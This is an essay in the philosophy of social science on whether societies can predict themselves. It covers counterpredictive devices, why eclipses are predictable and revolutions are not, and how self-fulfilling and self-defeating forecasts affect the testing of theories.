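One member of a society, A, might still be able to predict the others if A had much larger computers and the others never learned of the forecasts. Even then, the society would not have predicted itself, because nobody would have predicted A. But if A is a small office that keeps its findings secret, the findings nobody predicted may make no difference to history.

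Like the argument about the wheel, the proof is also limited to the content of future knowledge and cannot show how much of history depends on that content.

### The box with two lights

A forecaster who has no contact with the people she studies does not have to predict her own behaviour, but she may have to once they hear her forecast. Popper argued in 1950, as Takács explains, that when a system acquires information about its predictor, the system's behaviour comes to depend on the predictor's. The two then form one system, so the predictor has to foresee its own actions. Popper wrote that only a "one-way membrane", which lets information pass to the predictor but not back, could prevent this.

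A simple box with a red light, a green light and a button for each colour illustrates the problem. At 11:59 a forecaster presses the button for the colour she expects to light up at noon. The red button makes the green light come on at noon, and the green button the red light. She knows how the box is wired, but any forecast she makes by pressing a button will be wrong. Philosophers call such a box a counterpredictive device.

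Michael Scriven raised the problem for human beings in a 1965 paper, "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior". He imagined someone who wants to defy predictions and has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor. She can work out the forecast without being told it, then do the opposite. Scriven concluded that nobody could rationally predict her choice from that information.

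David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both the predictor and the person he is predicting could finish their calculations. The predictor must follow her reasoning to its end to predict her choice, and she must follow his to defy him. The longer either one calculates, the more time the other needs, so there may be no pair of times long enough for both.

This is a good reply to Scriven, whose defier has to reconstruct the forecast. It doesn't help anyone trying to predict the box, which receives the forecast through a button and has a minute to react. Rummens and Cuypers stress this fixed gap between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who could wait until the box had no time left to respond might get the colour right, but she would hardly be predicting any more.

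They let P be the forecast and A the action, each either 0 or 1. A correct forecast requires P = A, but the wiring ensures that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

More information about the box would not help. Suppose everybody knows that the forecaster presses 0 whenever she can find no solution. Then everybody, including her, knows that the box will do 1. But she can't turn this knowledge into a correct forecast, because if she pressed 1 the box would do 0. An observer outside the universe could predict both her forecast and the box's response. The available information therefore settles the outcome, contrary to what Scriven inferred, but the predictor can't correctly announce it to the thing she is predicting. This problem is not peculiar to human beings, since a box with a few wires is enough to produce it.

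### What exactly fails?

The box seems to conflict with determinism. A predictor inside the world that knew the complete state of the universe and all its laws could presumably deduce which light would come on, yet the box would make its prediction false. Ismael calls such a predictor a natural oracle and argues that determinism gives no reason to think one could exist.

In Newton's physics, no list of past events is enough to fix a future one, because a body missing from the list might exert a force that changes the result. The predictor also has to know that the list is complete, and collecting more events cannot establish that. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, nothing travels faster than light. Light takes about eight minutes to reach Earth from the Sun, so a solar flare at 11:55 could disturb a radio receiver on Earth at 12:04, but nobody on Earth could know about the flare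 at noon. According to Ismael, there are always influences like this, which affect a future event but which anyone trying to predict it cannot know about.

That is a strong argument against a Laplacean demon living among us, but it is a poor explanation of why the forecaster fails with the box. She can know everything that matters about the wiring and the battery and still fail, even if no distant flare interferes. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, makes a similar objection to explanations that rely on small measurement errors growing over time. An engineer could build the box to respond quickly and reliably enough that such errors make no difference.

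Ismael's other explanation does apply to the box. To work out which light will come on, the forecaster needs to know the box's input, which is her own forecast. The past affects the light only through the forecast she is still trying to decide on. If somebody else pressed the button, she could predict the result at once.

Syrakos uses a row of dominoes to explain most of the remaining puzzle. The last domino will fall unless a heavy block props it up. A player must forecast whether it will fall, but to indicate "fall" she must place the block so that it props the domino up, and to indicate "stand" she must place it where it doesn't. Described without the word "forecast", her task is to make a propped domino fall or an unpropped one stay up, which no one would expect her to manage. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, likewise see no need to deny that natural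 oracles are possible. It is incoherent to suppose both that someone correctly predicts you will eat eggs tomorrow and that you skip the eggs because you heard the prediction.

Dorst accepts that the combination is impossible but asks what stops a demon from having the knowledge it needs. He answers that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, so a demon that is going to meet such a box cannot yet know the laws. That is a large conclusion to draw from such a simple device, and the incoherence that Garrett and Joaquin point out arises on any theory of laws.

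Victor Gijsbers, whose case Takács defends, attributes the failure instead to Turing's theorem about which programs stop. He argues that even a predictor outside the universe fails if a device inside the universe can run the same calculation and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Syrakos objects that the theorem concerns what a program will do over unlimited time, but the box has to light up by noon. Anyone can find out what a program does in its first thousand steps by running it. Gijsbers is right that a device that can calculate the forecast doesn't need to hear it. But the device also has to finish the calculation in time, so Lewis and Richardson's question still applies.

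### Secret forecasts and imperfect contrarians

The box cannot react to a forecast in a sealed envelope, so a second forecaster who watches the first press the red button can write down "green" and be right. Similarly, a researcher who knows what a newspaper is about to predict, and how its readers tend to react, may be able to predict both the article's effect and the final outcome, as long as she keeps her own forecast from the readers.

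Secrecy works less well when people can guess the forecast, and Scriven's version is more useful than the box for this case. If the police secretly use last year's burglary records to decide which streets to patrol, burglars who know where those burglaries took place can guess the patrols well enough to go elsewhere, without reproducing the whole calculation.

Some forecasts about the box remain true however many people hear them, such as the conditional prediction "If someone presses red, the green light will come on." But the forecaster cannot press a button that correctly names the colour of the light.

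The box is also an extreme case. A device with two lights can respond to the two possible forecasts in four ways:

| Rule | Light after the forecast "red" | Light after the forecast "green" | Forecasts that come true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always red | Red | Red | "Red" |
| Always green | Green | Green | "Green" |
| Obeys the forecast | Red | Green | Both |
| Opposes the forecast | Green | Red | None |

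Rummens and Cuypers describe the obedient rule as an exception and expect that, in general, no correct forecast will exist when the outcome depends on the forecast. This is too pessimistic when there are only two possible outcomes. In that case, only the rule of always doing the opposite of the forecast leaves no fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays correct once the device has received it. The paradox therefore depends on that one rule, though the table doesn't show how often people follow each rule.

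People do sometimes defy a forecast of what they will do. Rummens and Cuypers cite psychological research on "reactance", a motive to resist pressure. But they think people usually oppose a forecast only under certain conditions, for example when they learn that the forecaster is trying to manipulate them. If someone predicts that you will help your neighbour mend a shed tomorrow, and you see no reason not to, you will probably help.

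A forecast about a group can come true even when some of its members are perfect contrarians. Suppose 1,000 people plan to vote, 560 for Smith and 440 for Jones, and a newspaper predicts that Smith will win. If 40 of Smith's supporters switch sides to spite the newspaper, Smith still wins by 520 to 480. If 70 switch, Jones wins by 510 to 490. So whether the forecast fails depends on how many people react and how close the race was, neither of which can be worked out from the logic of the box.

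## Why can eclipses be predicted when revolutions cannot?

The Moon, unlike the box with two lights, does not react to forecasts, and astronomers can predict where it will be centuries from now. Historicists hoped that social scientists could make similar predictions about society. Popper illustrated their reasoning in his 1948 lecture by saying that, on their view, if a social scientist in 1780 had known half as much about society as the Babylonian astrologers knew about the sky, he should have been able to predict the French Revolution.

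Popper replied that the historicists had misunderstood astronomy. He argued that astronomers can forecast eclipses far ahead because the solar system is unusual in some ways, and that scientists who study other parts of nature can seldom do the same.

### How to derive an eclipse

A solar eclipse occurs when the Moon passes between the Sun and the Earth and its shadow falls on the Earth. Astronomers derive the forecast much as the doctor derived the scarlet-fever rash, by combining a conditional prediction with facts:

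1. If bodies have certain masses, positions and velocities at one time, and nothing else disturbs them, Newton's laws of motion and gravitation imply where they will be at any later time.
2. On a certain date the Sun, the Earth and the Moon had these masses, positions and velocities.
3. Nothing else will disturb them enough to matter.
4. So on a certain later date the Moon will pass between the Sun and the Earth.

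The third line is true because the solar system is what Popper called well isolated, with immense regions of empty space separating it from other large bodies. He regarded this isolation as an accident.

A system can count as isolated despite disturbances, as long as astronomers can find and calculate the ones that matter. In 1705 Edmond Halley forecast that a comet last seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758. Before it appeared, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues calculated that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it by 618 days. They expected it to pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, and it did so in mid-March.

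Popper added that the system must be stationary, meaning that the conditions governing it stay the same, and recurrent, meaning that it keeps returning to nearly the same arrangement. The Babylonians, who had no theory of gravity, relied on recurrence to predict eclipses. An eclipse happens when the Moon is new or full at about the time it crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. 223 lunar months last about 6,585.32 days, nearly the same as the 6,585.36 days or so in which the Moon makes 242 northward crossings. Eclipses therefore tend to repeat after 18 years and ten or eleven days. For example, the total eclipse that crossed Europe on 11 August 1999 was followed by one in the United States on 21 August 2017.

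The two periods differ by about an hour, so the match gets slightly worse with each cycle, and a series of solar eclipses ends after twelve to fifteen centuries. Someone who knew only the cycle would eventually forecast an eclipse that did not happen, but an astronomer using Newton's laws can calculate when the series will end.

Popper's three conditions are stricter than the derivation requires. In March 1993 astronomers discovered Shoemaker–Levy 9, a comet orbiting Jupiter in pieces. Within months they forecast that it would hit the planet in July 1994, and it did. Nobody had ever watched a comet hit a planet, and this one could do so only once. The astronomers had laws, measurements and an isolated system, so they did not need recurrence. Recurrence matters most to forecasters who have no law to work from, such as the Babylonians and, according to Popper's followers, the historicists.

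### What France lacked

A forecaster in 1780 could not have begun a similar derivation for the French Revolution. The German historian Eduard Meyer argued that natural scientists are no better than historians at predicting particular events. They know that dynamite explodes when someone lights it, but not whether the explosion will kill a given person. Jordan answered that the scientist only needs more facts, such as where the person was standing. The historian has no law like the one about dynamite, so more facts would not be enough.

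Jordan examined the laws that Marxists proposed and found that no forecast follows from them. One such law was that a society's relations of production (roughly, who owns and controls what) must conform to its productive forces. The Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin claimed that Marxists could predict the direction of social processes, but he conceded that they could not predict when events would happen, because they did not know how fast those processes moved. An eclipse forecast without a date could hardly be wrong, but it would be of little use to anyone who wanted to see the eclipse.

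Suppose somebody did find a law, for example that a revolution follows whenever a government cannot pay its debts, bread is scarce and soldiers refuse to fire on crowds. To predict the French Revolution from this law in 1780, a forecaster would also have had to know that France would meet these conditions in 1789. But France was not isolated, since a war in America added heavily to the crown's debts, and drought and hail ruined much of the harvest of 1788. France was not stationary either. In 1789 the king summoned the Estates General, an assembly that had not met since 1614, and its members soon claimed powers that no French assembly had held before.

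France was not recurrent either, at least in the ways that mattered most. Popper accepted that history repeats itself to some extent, as in how new religions arise, but he thought its most striking developments do not repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger version of his argument, in which every historical event is unique and unconditional scientific forecasts of history are therefore impossible in principle.

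Every eclipse is unique, as every revolution is, so uniqueness can't explain why only eclipses can be predicted. The eclipse of 2017 passed over different towns from the eclipse of 1999, under different clouds. Astronomers can ignore these differences because their laws involve only masses, positions and velocities. A historian could ignore the differences between revolutions if she had a law that involved only what they have in common. The argument from isolation and stability is better, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that societies are harder or easier to forecast depending on how isolated they are and how quickly they change.

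### Most of nature is not like the solar system

Popper emphasised that isolated, stationary and recurrent systems are rare in nature too. Apart from the solar system, he found them mainly in biology. A biologist can predict that a caterpillar will become a butterfly because the species changes so slowly that she can treat it as fixed, but she cannot predict what its descendants will look like in ten million years. Popper held that no law determines the direction of evolution, and he called the belief in one a typical nineteenth-century mistake.

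Many physical events are also hard to predict. Geologists understand a good deal about how earthquakes happen, but they cannot predict the day the next large one will strike Tokyo. A leaf falling from a tower on a windy day obeys the same laws of motion as the Moon, yet no physicist can say a minute in advance where it will land.

The political scientist Hans Morgenthau had argued that uncertainty makes the social sciences less useful in practice. Popper thought that only a disappointed historicist would despair over this, since predicting eclipses is not the main use of physics either. An engineer who says that a bridge will hold if the lorries on it weigh less than forty tonnes has made a useful prediction, even though she does not know which lorries will cross it next year.

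The historicist's comparison therefore fails for a reason that has little to do with human beings. The weather lacks most of what makes eclipses predictable, even when no people are involved.

### Why a trend cannot replace a law

Popper's standard example, quoted by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, shows how a law supports a prediction. Threads of a certain structure break if they carry more than one pound, so if somebody hangs two pounds on a thread with that structure, it will break. Historicists might reply that they can rely on clear trends in history instead, but without a law they could not draw this kind of conclusion.

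If somebody hangs half a pound on the thread instead, the same law implies that it will hold. The law can be used when conditions change because it relates each condition to a result. Suppose a workshop owner notices that his threads have held every day this year. This trend may continue, but he can't use it to predict what will happen when a customer sends a heavier weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a trend is logically only a singular statement about what has happened in a particular place and period.

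Air travel is an example of a trend that broke. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, with growth in most years. In 2020 they carried about 1.8 billion. The growth had depended on open borders and on people's willingness to sit close together, and the COVID-19 pandemic removed both conditions. A forecast for 2020 that extended the trend would have been too high by billions of passengers. The conditional prediction "if governments close their borders, air travel will collapse" was true both before and during the pandemic, but it could not be used to predict when governments would close them. Traffic recovered after the borders reopened, and by 2024 it had passed its 2019 peak.

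Astronomers have to be careful with trends too. The Moon is moving away from the Earth by about 3.8 centimetres a year. They can't simply extend this rate over billions of years, because it depends on the tides, and the tides depend on the shape of the oceans, which changes as the continents move.

Trends can support some predictions, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that no prediction, conditional or unconditional, can be based on a trend is too strong. Farmer and Lafond's work on the costs of technologies showed that people can extend trends and estimate fairly well how wrong the resulting forecasts are likely to be. Jordan likewise accepts that near-term population forecasts can succeed while the causes of births and deaths stay much the same. But a trend cannot support the claim that something *must* happen, which is what historicists wanted to say about socialism.

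### Announcing an eclipse does not move the Moon

The other well-known contrast between astronomy and social science is in the effect of publishing a forecast. The English logician John Venn described it in 1889, in a passage quoted by Stenner (1963) in *Paradox, Prediction and Self-Vitiating Hypotheses*. Publishing the *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of tables for navigators, has no effect on the paths of the planets, but Venn thought that publishing a prediction about people's conduct would almost certainly affect what they did, unless they never saw it or could not understand it. He was arguing against John Stuart Mill, who hoped that social scientists would learn to predict how large numbers of people behave.

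Venn called the published forecast a "disturbance" that the forecaster had not allowed for. Such a disturbance means that Popper's condition of isolation is not met. The Moon is isolated from almanacs as well as from distant stars, but people can usually read a forecast about themselves.

Venn also said that such a disturbance invalidates the forecaster's conclusion. Stenner objected that the conclusion still follows from the premises. The fault is therefore in the premises, and the eclipse derivation suggests where. Suppose that astronomers forecast that an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years, so governments send a spacecraft to push it aside, and the asteroid misses. The laws of physics still hold, and the engineers used them to aim the spacecraft. But the premise that nothing else would disturb the asteroid became false because people believed the forecast.

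People can now change an asteroid's orbit. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, uses an imaginary asteroid to argue that a forecast from natural science can defeat itself. His real example is the snow leopard. Several decades ago many scientists expected it to die out soon, governments and conservation groups acted, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classifying it as endangered. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Union still listed the population as decreasing, and a change of category does not show what would have happened without the warnings. Still, a warning that a species is in danger can clearly lead people to save it.

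An eclipse forecast does not change the eclipse, because nobody has both the means and a reason to move the Moon. It does affect other events. Before the April 2024 eclipse, for example, many hotels along its path across the United States raised their prices.

Many regularities in social life, unlike the law of gravitation, depend on what people believe, including what they believe about the regularity itself. If analysts find that share prices usually rise in January, investors who learn of this will buy in December, and the January rise will shrink. Popper could reply that the January rise was only a trend, and that a genuine law would have included what investors know. That reply preserves his distinction between laws and trends, but it also means that social scientists have fewer laws than they might have thought.

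### The missile and the wheat farmers

The American sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, argued that predictions can influence what they predict in human affairs but not in nature. He wrote that a forecast of the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit, whereas a rumour that a bank is insolvent can cause the bank to fail. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum quotes him in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963) as saying that predictions of this kind are "not found among predictions about the world of nature".

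Grünbaum had disputed this in 1956 with the example of a guided missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss its target if it stays on its present course. The computer's result reaches the missile as new instructions, and the missile changes course and hits the target. Every step obeys the laws of physics, and the change of course makes the original prediction false. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from wheat farmers planting less after hearing that there will be a glut.

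The philosopher Roger Buck answered in 1963 that the missile does not count because it responds to commands, whereas the farmers act on a belief. By his definition, a prediction is reflexive only if it works through people's beliefs. Grünbaum replied that he had been criticising Merton's account, not Buck's. Buck concluded that they were engaged in "a polite exercise of talking past each other". Harel agrees, because each man's definition had already determined his answer.

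The dispute was less empty than that suggests, since the physical examples differ from the social ones in an important way. Stenner imagined rockets carrying bombs to Mars, where they explode in a pattern that spells out a forecast of the planet's orbit and so push it off course. The philosopher Ernest Nagel described an anti-aircraft gun whose computer calculates the correct aim, but the signals that carry the calculation to the gun disturb the equipment, and the shot misses. The meaning of the message is irrelevant in Stenner's case, because bombs that spelled out an unrelated message would have moved Mars just as far. Nagel's signals may also disturb the equipment regardless of what they mean.

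The missile is different because the result of the calculation matters. If the computer had predicted a hit, there would have been no reason to send new instructions. Many cars now have a similar device. The car's computer predicts a collision with the vehicle in front and applies the brakes, which prevents the collision. It seems odd to say that the brakes believe anything, but the forecast still fails because of its content, as the glut forecast did with the farmers. Grünbaum's example therefore refutes the claim that only human beliefs can link a prediction to its own failure.

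The objection to Merton is weaker if he meant nature apart from the machines people build. In a version of his passage quoted in *Self-fulfilling prophecy*, he denies that the pattern occurs in the world of nature, "untouched by human hands". That wording excludes missiles and cars. But the narrower claim no longer separates the social sciences from the natural sciences, because physicists and engineers also study missiles.

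### Why Popper gave up the contrast

Popper once shared Merton's view but gave it up because expectations play a part in biology, "even in molecular biology", as he puts it in *Unended Quest*. His refutation of that view was the starting point for his 1950 paper on indeterminism.

Popper gives no biological example in the autobiography, but a simple one would be a dog that expects strangers to be hostile. It growls at a visitor, the visitor raises a stick, and the dog's expectation comes true. It is harder to see how the idea applies to molecules, but elsewhere in the book Popper uses "expectation" very broadly. He writes that any organism, even an amoeba, evolves an expectation about its surroundings by adjusting to them, and he regards this expectation as an early, unconscious form of a theory. In this sense a cell can have expectations, though it has no beliefs that it could put into words.

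In this broad sense, the Oedipus effect is not peculiar to social science. But Popper had to widen the term to include animals, because he originally used it for the influence of a *prediction*. Animals can act on their own expectations and make them come true, but they do not respond to the forecasts that zoologists publish. Social scientists have to deal with both kinds of influence.

Harel distinguishes agents, which act on their beliefs to achieve their goals, from everything else. He concludes that people are the only agents we know of, but that nothing in principle prevents animals, aliens, robots or advanced AI systems from being agents too. His view of animals is doubtful, because a crow that flies off when a boy picks up a stone seems to act on a belief about what the boy will do. If so, crows are agents, but they do not react to published forecasts of their behavior.

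The remaining difference is who reacts to the forecast. When a forecast in natural science changes the event it describes, the change usually comes from outside the system being described. An asteroid does not react to a forecast of its path, and the engineers who deflect it were not part of the calculation. The scientist can therefore forecast what will happen under given conditions and leave others to decide whether to change those conditions. In a social forecast, the people who hear it are often the same people whose conduct it describes. A zoologist who forecasts snow leopard numbers may have to allow for how governments will respond to the forecast, but not for any response from the leopards. An economist who forecasts the wheat harvest has to allow for how farmers will respond, because they both read the forecast and plant the wheat.

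## How does a published forecast change the event, and can it still test a theory?

A published forecast of the wheat price can change the price only through a series of steps. Farmers hear the forecast and believe it, they plant less wheat than they otherwise would have, and the smaller harvest raises the price. The forecast doesn't have this effect if farmers distrust the forecaster, if they have already sown their fields, or if too few of them react to affect a large market.

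In Buck's version of this example, which Harel quotes, an agricultural economist forecasts a glut and a sharp fall in the price. In response, so many growers switch land to other uses that the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little.

### Why the glut forecast fails and the bank rumour comes true

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a story in which the same kind of chain has the opposite result. In 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some factory workers queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and the bank soon fails, though without the rumour it would have survived for many years.

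A sound bank can fail in this way because it lends out most of the money it takes in. Suppose 1,000 people have each deposited $100, and the bank has $20,000 in cash and loans worth $90,000. That is more than enough to cover the $100,000 it owes, but if it sells loans in a hurry it gets only half their value. It can pay 300 people at once and still have enough to repay the others later. If 400 people come, it has to sell $40,000 of loans for $20,000, which leaves it with loans worth $50,000 and debts of $60,000. So a rumour makes itself true if it sends 400 people to the bank, but not if it sends 200, unless their queue frightens others into coming.

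Farmers and depositors react differently because their interests differ. A farmer earns more from wheat when other farmers grow little of it, so news that everyone is planting wheat gives her a reason to plant barley. A depositor who hears that everyone is withdrawing has a reason to withdraw too, because the last people in the queue may get nothing. In general, a forecast of what most people will do tends to defeat itself if people gain by doing the opposite of others, and to fulfil itself if they gain by doing the same.

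A depositor may be right to withdraw her savings even if she thinks the rumour is probably false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, points out that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If she withdraws her savings from a sound bank, she has wasted a morning. If she leaves them in a failing one, she may lose everything, and waiting for better evidence makes that more likely.

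Popper's example, which he gave while setting out the historicists' case, combines both tendencies. Suppose people believe a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Shareholders want to sell at the top, so they sell on the third day, and prices fall a day earlier than forecast. Like depositors, they want to act before the others do. Their expectation of a fall both causes it and makes the forecast date wrong. Shareholders who foresee the rush on the third day will sell on the second, and those who foresee that will sell on the first, so prices may never rise.

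People may react to a forecast that describes someone else's behaviour. Suppose a minister reads the wheat forecast and promises to buy any surplus at last year's price. Farmers then have no reason to switch crops, so the glut arrives as forecast, but the price does not fall. Authorities usually act on a warning to prevent what it describes, as governments did when they protected the snow leopard. They can also cause it by accident. In Biggs's example, police expect an unruly crowd to turn violent and attack it first, so people who would have gone home peacefully fight back.

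An authority can also take away people's reason to react. According to Merton, an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the federal government set up deposit insurance, the average was 28 a year. An insured depositor can believe the rumour and still leave her money in the bank. Other banking laws changed at about the same time, so insurance may not explain the whole drop.

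Merton's story is also a poor guide to how American banks usually failed. Biggs reviewed the historical studies and found good evidence that runs made sound banks suspend payments for a time, but little evidence that runs often ruined such banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, which he identifies as the setting of the story, the banks that failed already differed in their finances from those that survived. Large depositors, who knew more about a bank's finances than other people, stayed confident in the solvent banks.

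Merton used the idea mainly to explain racial discrimination. White trade unionists regarded black workers as strikebreakers and kept them out of their unions. Thousands of black workers, shut out of unions and many jobs, then accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists saw this as proof they had been right. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because the strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit black workers.

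Biggs is less sure about another of Merton's cases, in which white people gave black children worse schools because they thought the children were less intelligent. He suspects this belief was more an excuse for hatred and fear than a cause of the worse schooling. If so, correcting it would not have improved the schools. Discrimination would still have caused the children's poor results, but the prediction would not have contributed to them.

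### From Merton's definition to Kopec's

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the view come true. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

His definition fits the bank, but it is hard to apply when there was no definite fact to be wrong about. Before the police attacked, the crowd may have been neither peaceful nor violent by nature. Biggs therefore asks instead whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. He also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what happened. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, since drivers know they do it only because everyone else does.

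Buck offered a definition that covers predictions that defeat themselves as well as those that fulfil themselves. As Harel quotes it, a prediction is reflexive if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. It would have turned out differently (true instead of false, or false instead of true) if the forecaster had kept it private rather than announcing it, or the reverse.
2. The people involved would not have held the beliefs that affected the outcome if the forecaster had made the other choice.
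3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about the announcement or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected by the forecaster or by others discussing the case.

The fourth condition excludes everyday announcements. If a newspaper reports that a crowd will gather in the square at noon, a crowd gathers because of the report, and nobody finds this puzzling. Grünbaum, in his *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, praised the distinction between normal and abnormal conditions as a sound way to mark out reflexive predictions in the social sciences. But the distinction makes the definition depend on what people are used to. If every economist came to expect farmers to respond to a glut forecast, the forecast would no longer count as reflexive, although the farmers would behave as before.

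Buck's definition also covers only people, which is why he could dismiss Grünbaum's missile. According to Harel, Mary Vetterling pointed this out in 1976 and preferred a definition George Romanos had proposed in 1973. Romanos called a prediction reflexive if the way someone formulates and spreads it helps cause it to come true or false. His definition requires neither beliefs nor anything abnormal.

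Harel thinks Romanos's definition of a self-fulfilling prediction is too broad because it leaves out beliefs. Suppose a scholar publishes an article predicting that the unrefereed journals in his field will publish 500 articles this year. They publish exactly 500, but would have published 499 without his. By Romanos's definition the prediction fulfilled itself, even if nobody read it. Although calling it self-fulfilling is not obviously wrong, the case doesn't involve people reacting to what a forecast says, which is what makes social forecasting difficult.

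Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, found Romanos's definition too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. Romanos counted an announcement as a "causal factor" if it was sufficient, in the circumstances, to bring about the event. Kopec replied that an announcement could be sufficient for an event that was going to happen anyway. If Smith's bank was about to fail because its borrowers had stopped paying, a published warning might have been enough to cause a run, but it would not have made a false prediction true. Kopec therefore calls a prediction *strongly reflexive* when announcing it is enough to switch it from false to true or from true to false.

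Hardly any social forecast is strictly sufficient for the outcome it predicts, because chance nearly always plays some part. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith loses only if all ten coins favour Jones, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Jones now leads by nine, and Smith can win only if all ten coins favour Smith. The announcement has raised Jones's chance of winning to 1,023 in 1,024, but it is not strictly sufficient for Jones to win.

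Kopec therefore introduced a wider class, *weakly reflexive* predictions, which includes the strongly reflexive ones. A prediction is weakly reflexive if announcing it makes the predicted event more likely (weakly self-fulfilling) or less likely (weakly self-frustrating). The effect can be large, as with Jones, or very small.

### How an announcement can mislead a test

The question matters to science because researchers test theories by checking their predictions. Kopec imagines an economist whose worthless theory implies that Smith's bank will soon collapse. The bank would have been fine if he had kept quiet, but he publishes his findings, customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. His prediction has come true even though his theory is still worthless. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite what happened as proof that he was right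 from the start.

The wheat forecast can lead people to the opposite error. Anyone who compares it with the actual price will think the economist misunderstood supply and demand, even though she may have understood them perfectly well. Grünbaum calls these two errors spurious confirmation and spurious disconfirmation, and credits Buck with showing how social scientists can deal with both.

As with the deflected asteroid, the economist can blame the false assumption that farmers would go on planting as before, rather than her theory. But if she does so after every failure, she is protecting her theory as Popper accused Marxists of protecting theirs. To say that a forecast failed because people listened to it, she needs separate evidence that they did, such as records showing that farmers sowed less wheat after the announcement.

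Kopec measures the strength of evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable an observation O is if a hypothesis H is true with how probable it is if H is false:

Pr(O given H) / Pr(O given not-H)

An observation supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is no evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1. If the economist's announcement makes the bank's collapse certain whether or not the theory is true, both probabilities are 1. The ratio is then 1, so the collapse is no evidence for or against the theory.

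Less powerful announcements can have stranger effects. Kopec imagines an election in which three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If she doesn't announce her prediction, each voter tosses a fair coin. When A votes for X, X wins unless B and C both choose Y, so X's chance is 3/4. When A votes for Y, X needs both of the other votes, so X's chance is 1/4. A win for X is therefore three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.

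The table shows this ratio under three reactions to the announcement. Since A starts by tossing a fair coin, we can also calculate how confident the analyst should be in her hypothesis after X has won.

| How the voters behave | Chance that X wins if A votes for X | Chance that X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio | Chance that A voted for X, given that X won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
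| No announcement: all three toss coins | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X; A and C toss coins | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| A tosses first and tells the others. If A chooses Y, B and C both vote for X; otherwise they toss coins | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43% |
| A tosses first and tells the others. If A chooses X, B and C both vote for X; otherwise they toss coins | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 80% |

Each of the three announcements makes X more likely to win, so each is self-fulfilling in Kopec's weak sense. But when B and C rally to X because A has chosen Y, a victory for X is evidence against the analyst's hypothesis, though she will count it as support if she doesn't know how they reacted. When B and C follow A's lead only if A chooses X, the victory supports her hypothesis more strongly than it would have without the announcement.

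Kopec admits that these examples are highly unrealistic. But they prove that a researcher who knows only that her announcement made an event more likely cannot tell whether this should raise or lower her trust in her theory.

His definition also misses some announcements that change the evidence. Suppose the announcement makes B vote for X and makes C vote for Y out of spite, while A still tosses a coin. X's chance of winning is still one half, so the prediction is not even weakly reflexive. But A's vote now decides the election, so a win for X proves that A voted for X. The value of the evidence depends on how closely the outcome correlates with the truth of the hypothesis after people have reacted, and an announcement can change that without changing the outcome's probability.

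### Is this only a statistical bias?

Cejka (2022), in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, agrees that announcing a prediction can change what an observation is evidence for, but regards this as a technical problem rather than a flaw in the method of social science. Cejka treats reflexivity as another statistical bias that standard econometric methods can in principle remove from the predictions researchers use to test theories.

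The example of the three voters partly supports Cejka. An analyst who knows that her announcement will win over B can use a ratio of 2 instead of 3 and draw the right conclusion. Kopec also expected researchers to build such knowledge into better models, so the two disagree less than their language suggests. But an analyst who doesn't know how the voters reacted can't tell whether the right ratio is 2, 3/4 or 4, and she can't work this out from the election result alone.

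Correcting for a forecast's effect can't recover information that the outcome does not contain. If Smith's bank was certain to fail once the economist had spoken, even a researcher who understood depositors perfectly would have to ignore the failure when judging the economist's theory. She would need other evidence, which often exists. Suppose the theory was that the bank would fail because of bad loans. She can't tell from the collapse alone whether bad loans or a panic caused it, but she may be able to find out from the bank's accounts whether borrowers were still paying.

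*Reflexive Measurement* (2022) makes a similar criticism of how social scientists deal with measurements that change what they measure. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target, describes a familiar example. The paper argues that social scientists too often automatically apply a statistical correction when they need a scientific theory of their measuring instrument. Similarly, to correct a forecast for the farmers' reaction, an economist needs a theory of how farmers use forecasts, and she has to test that theory too.

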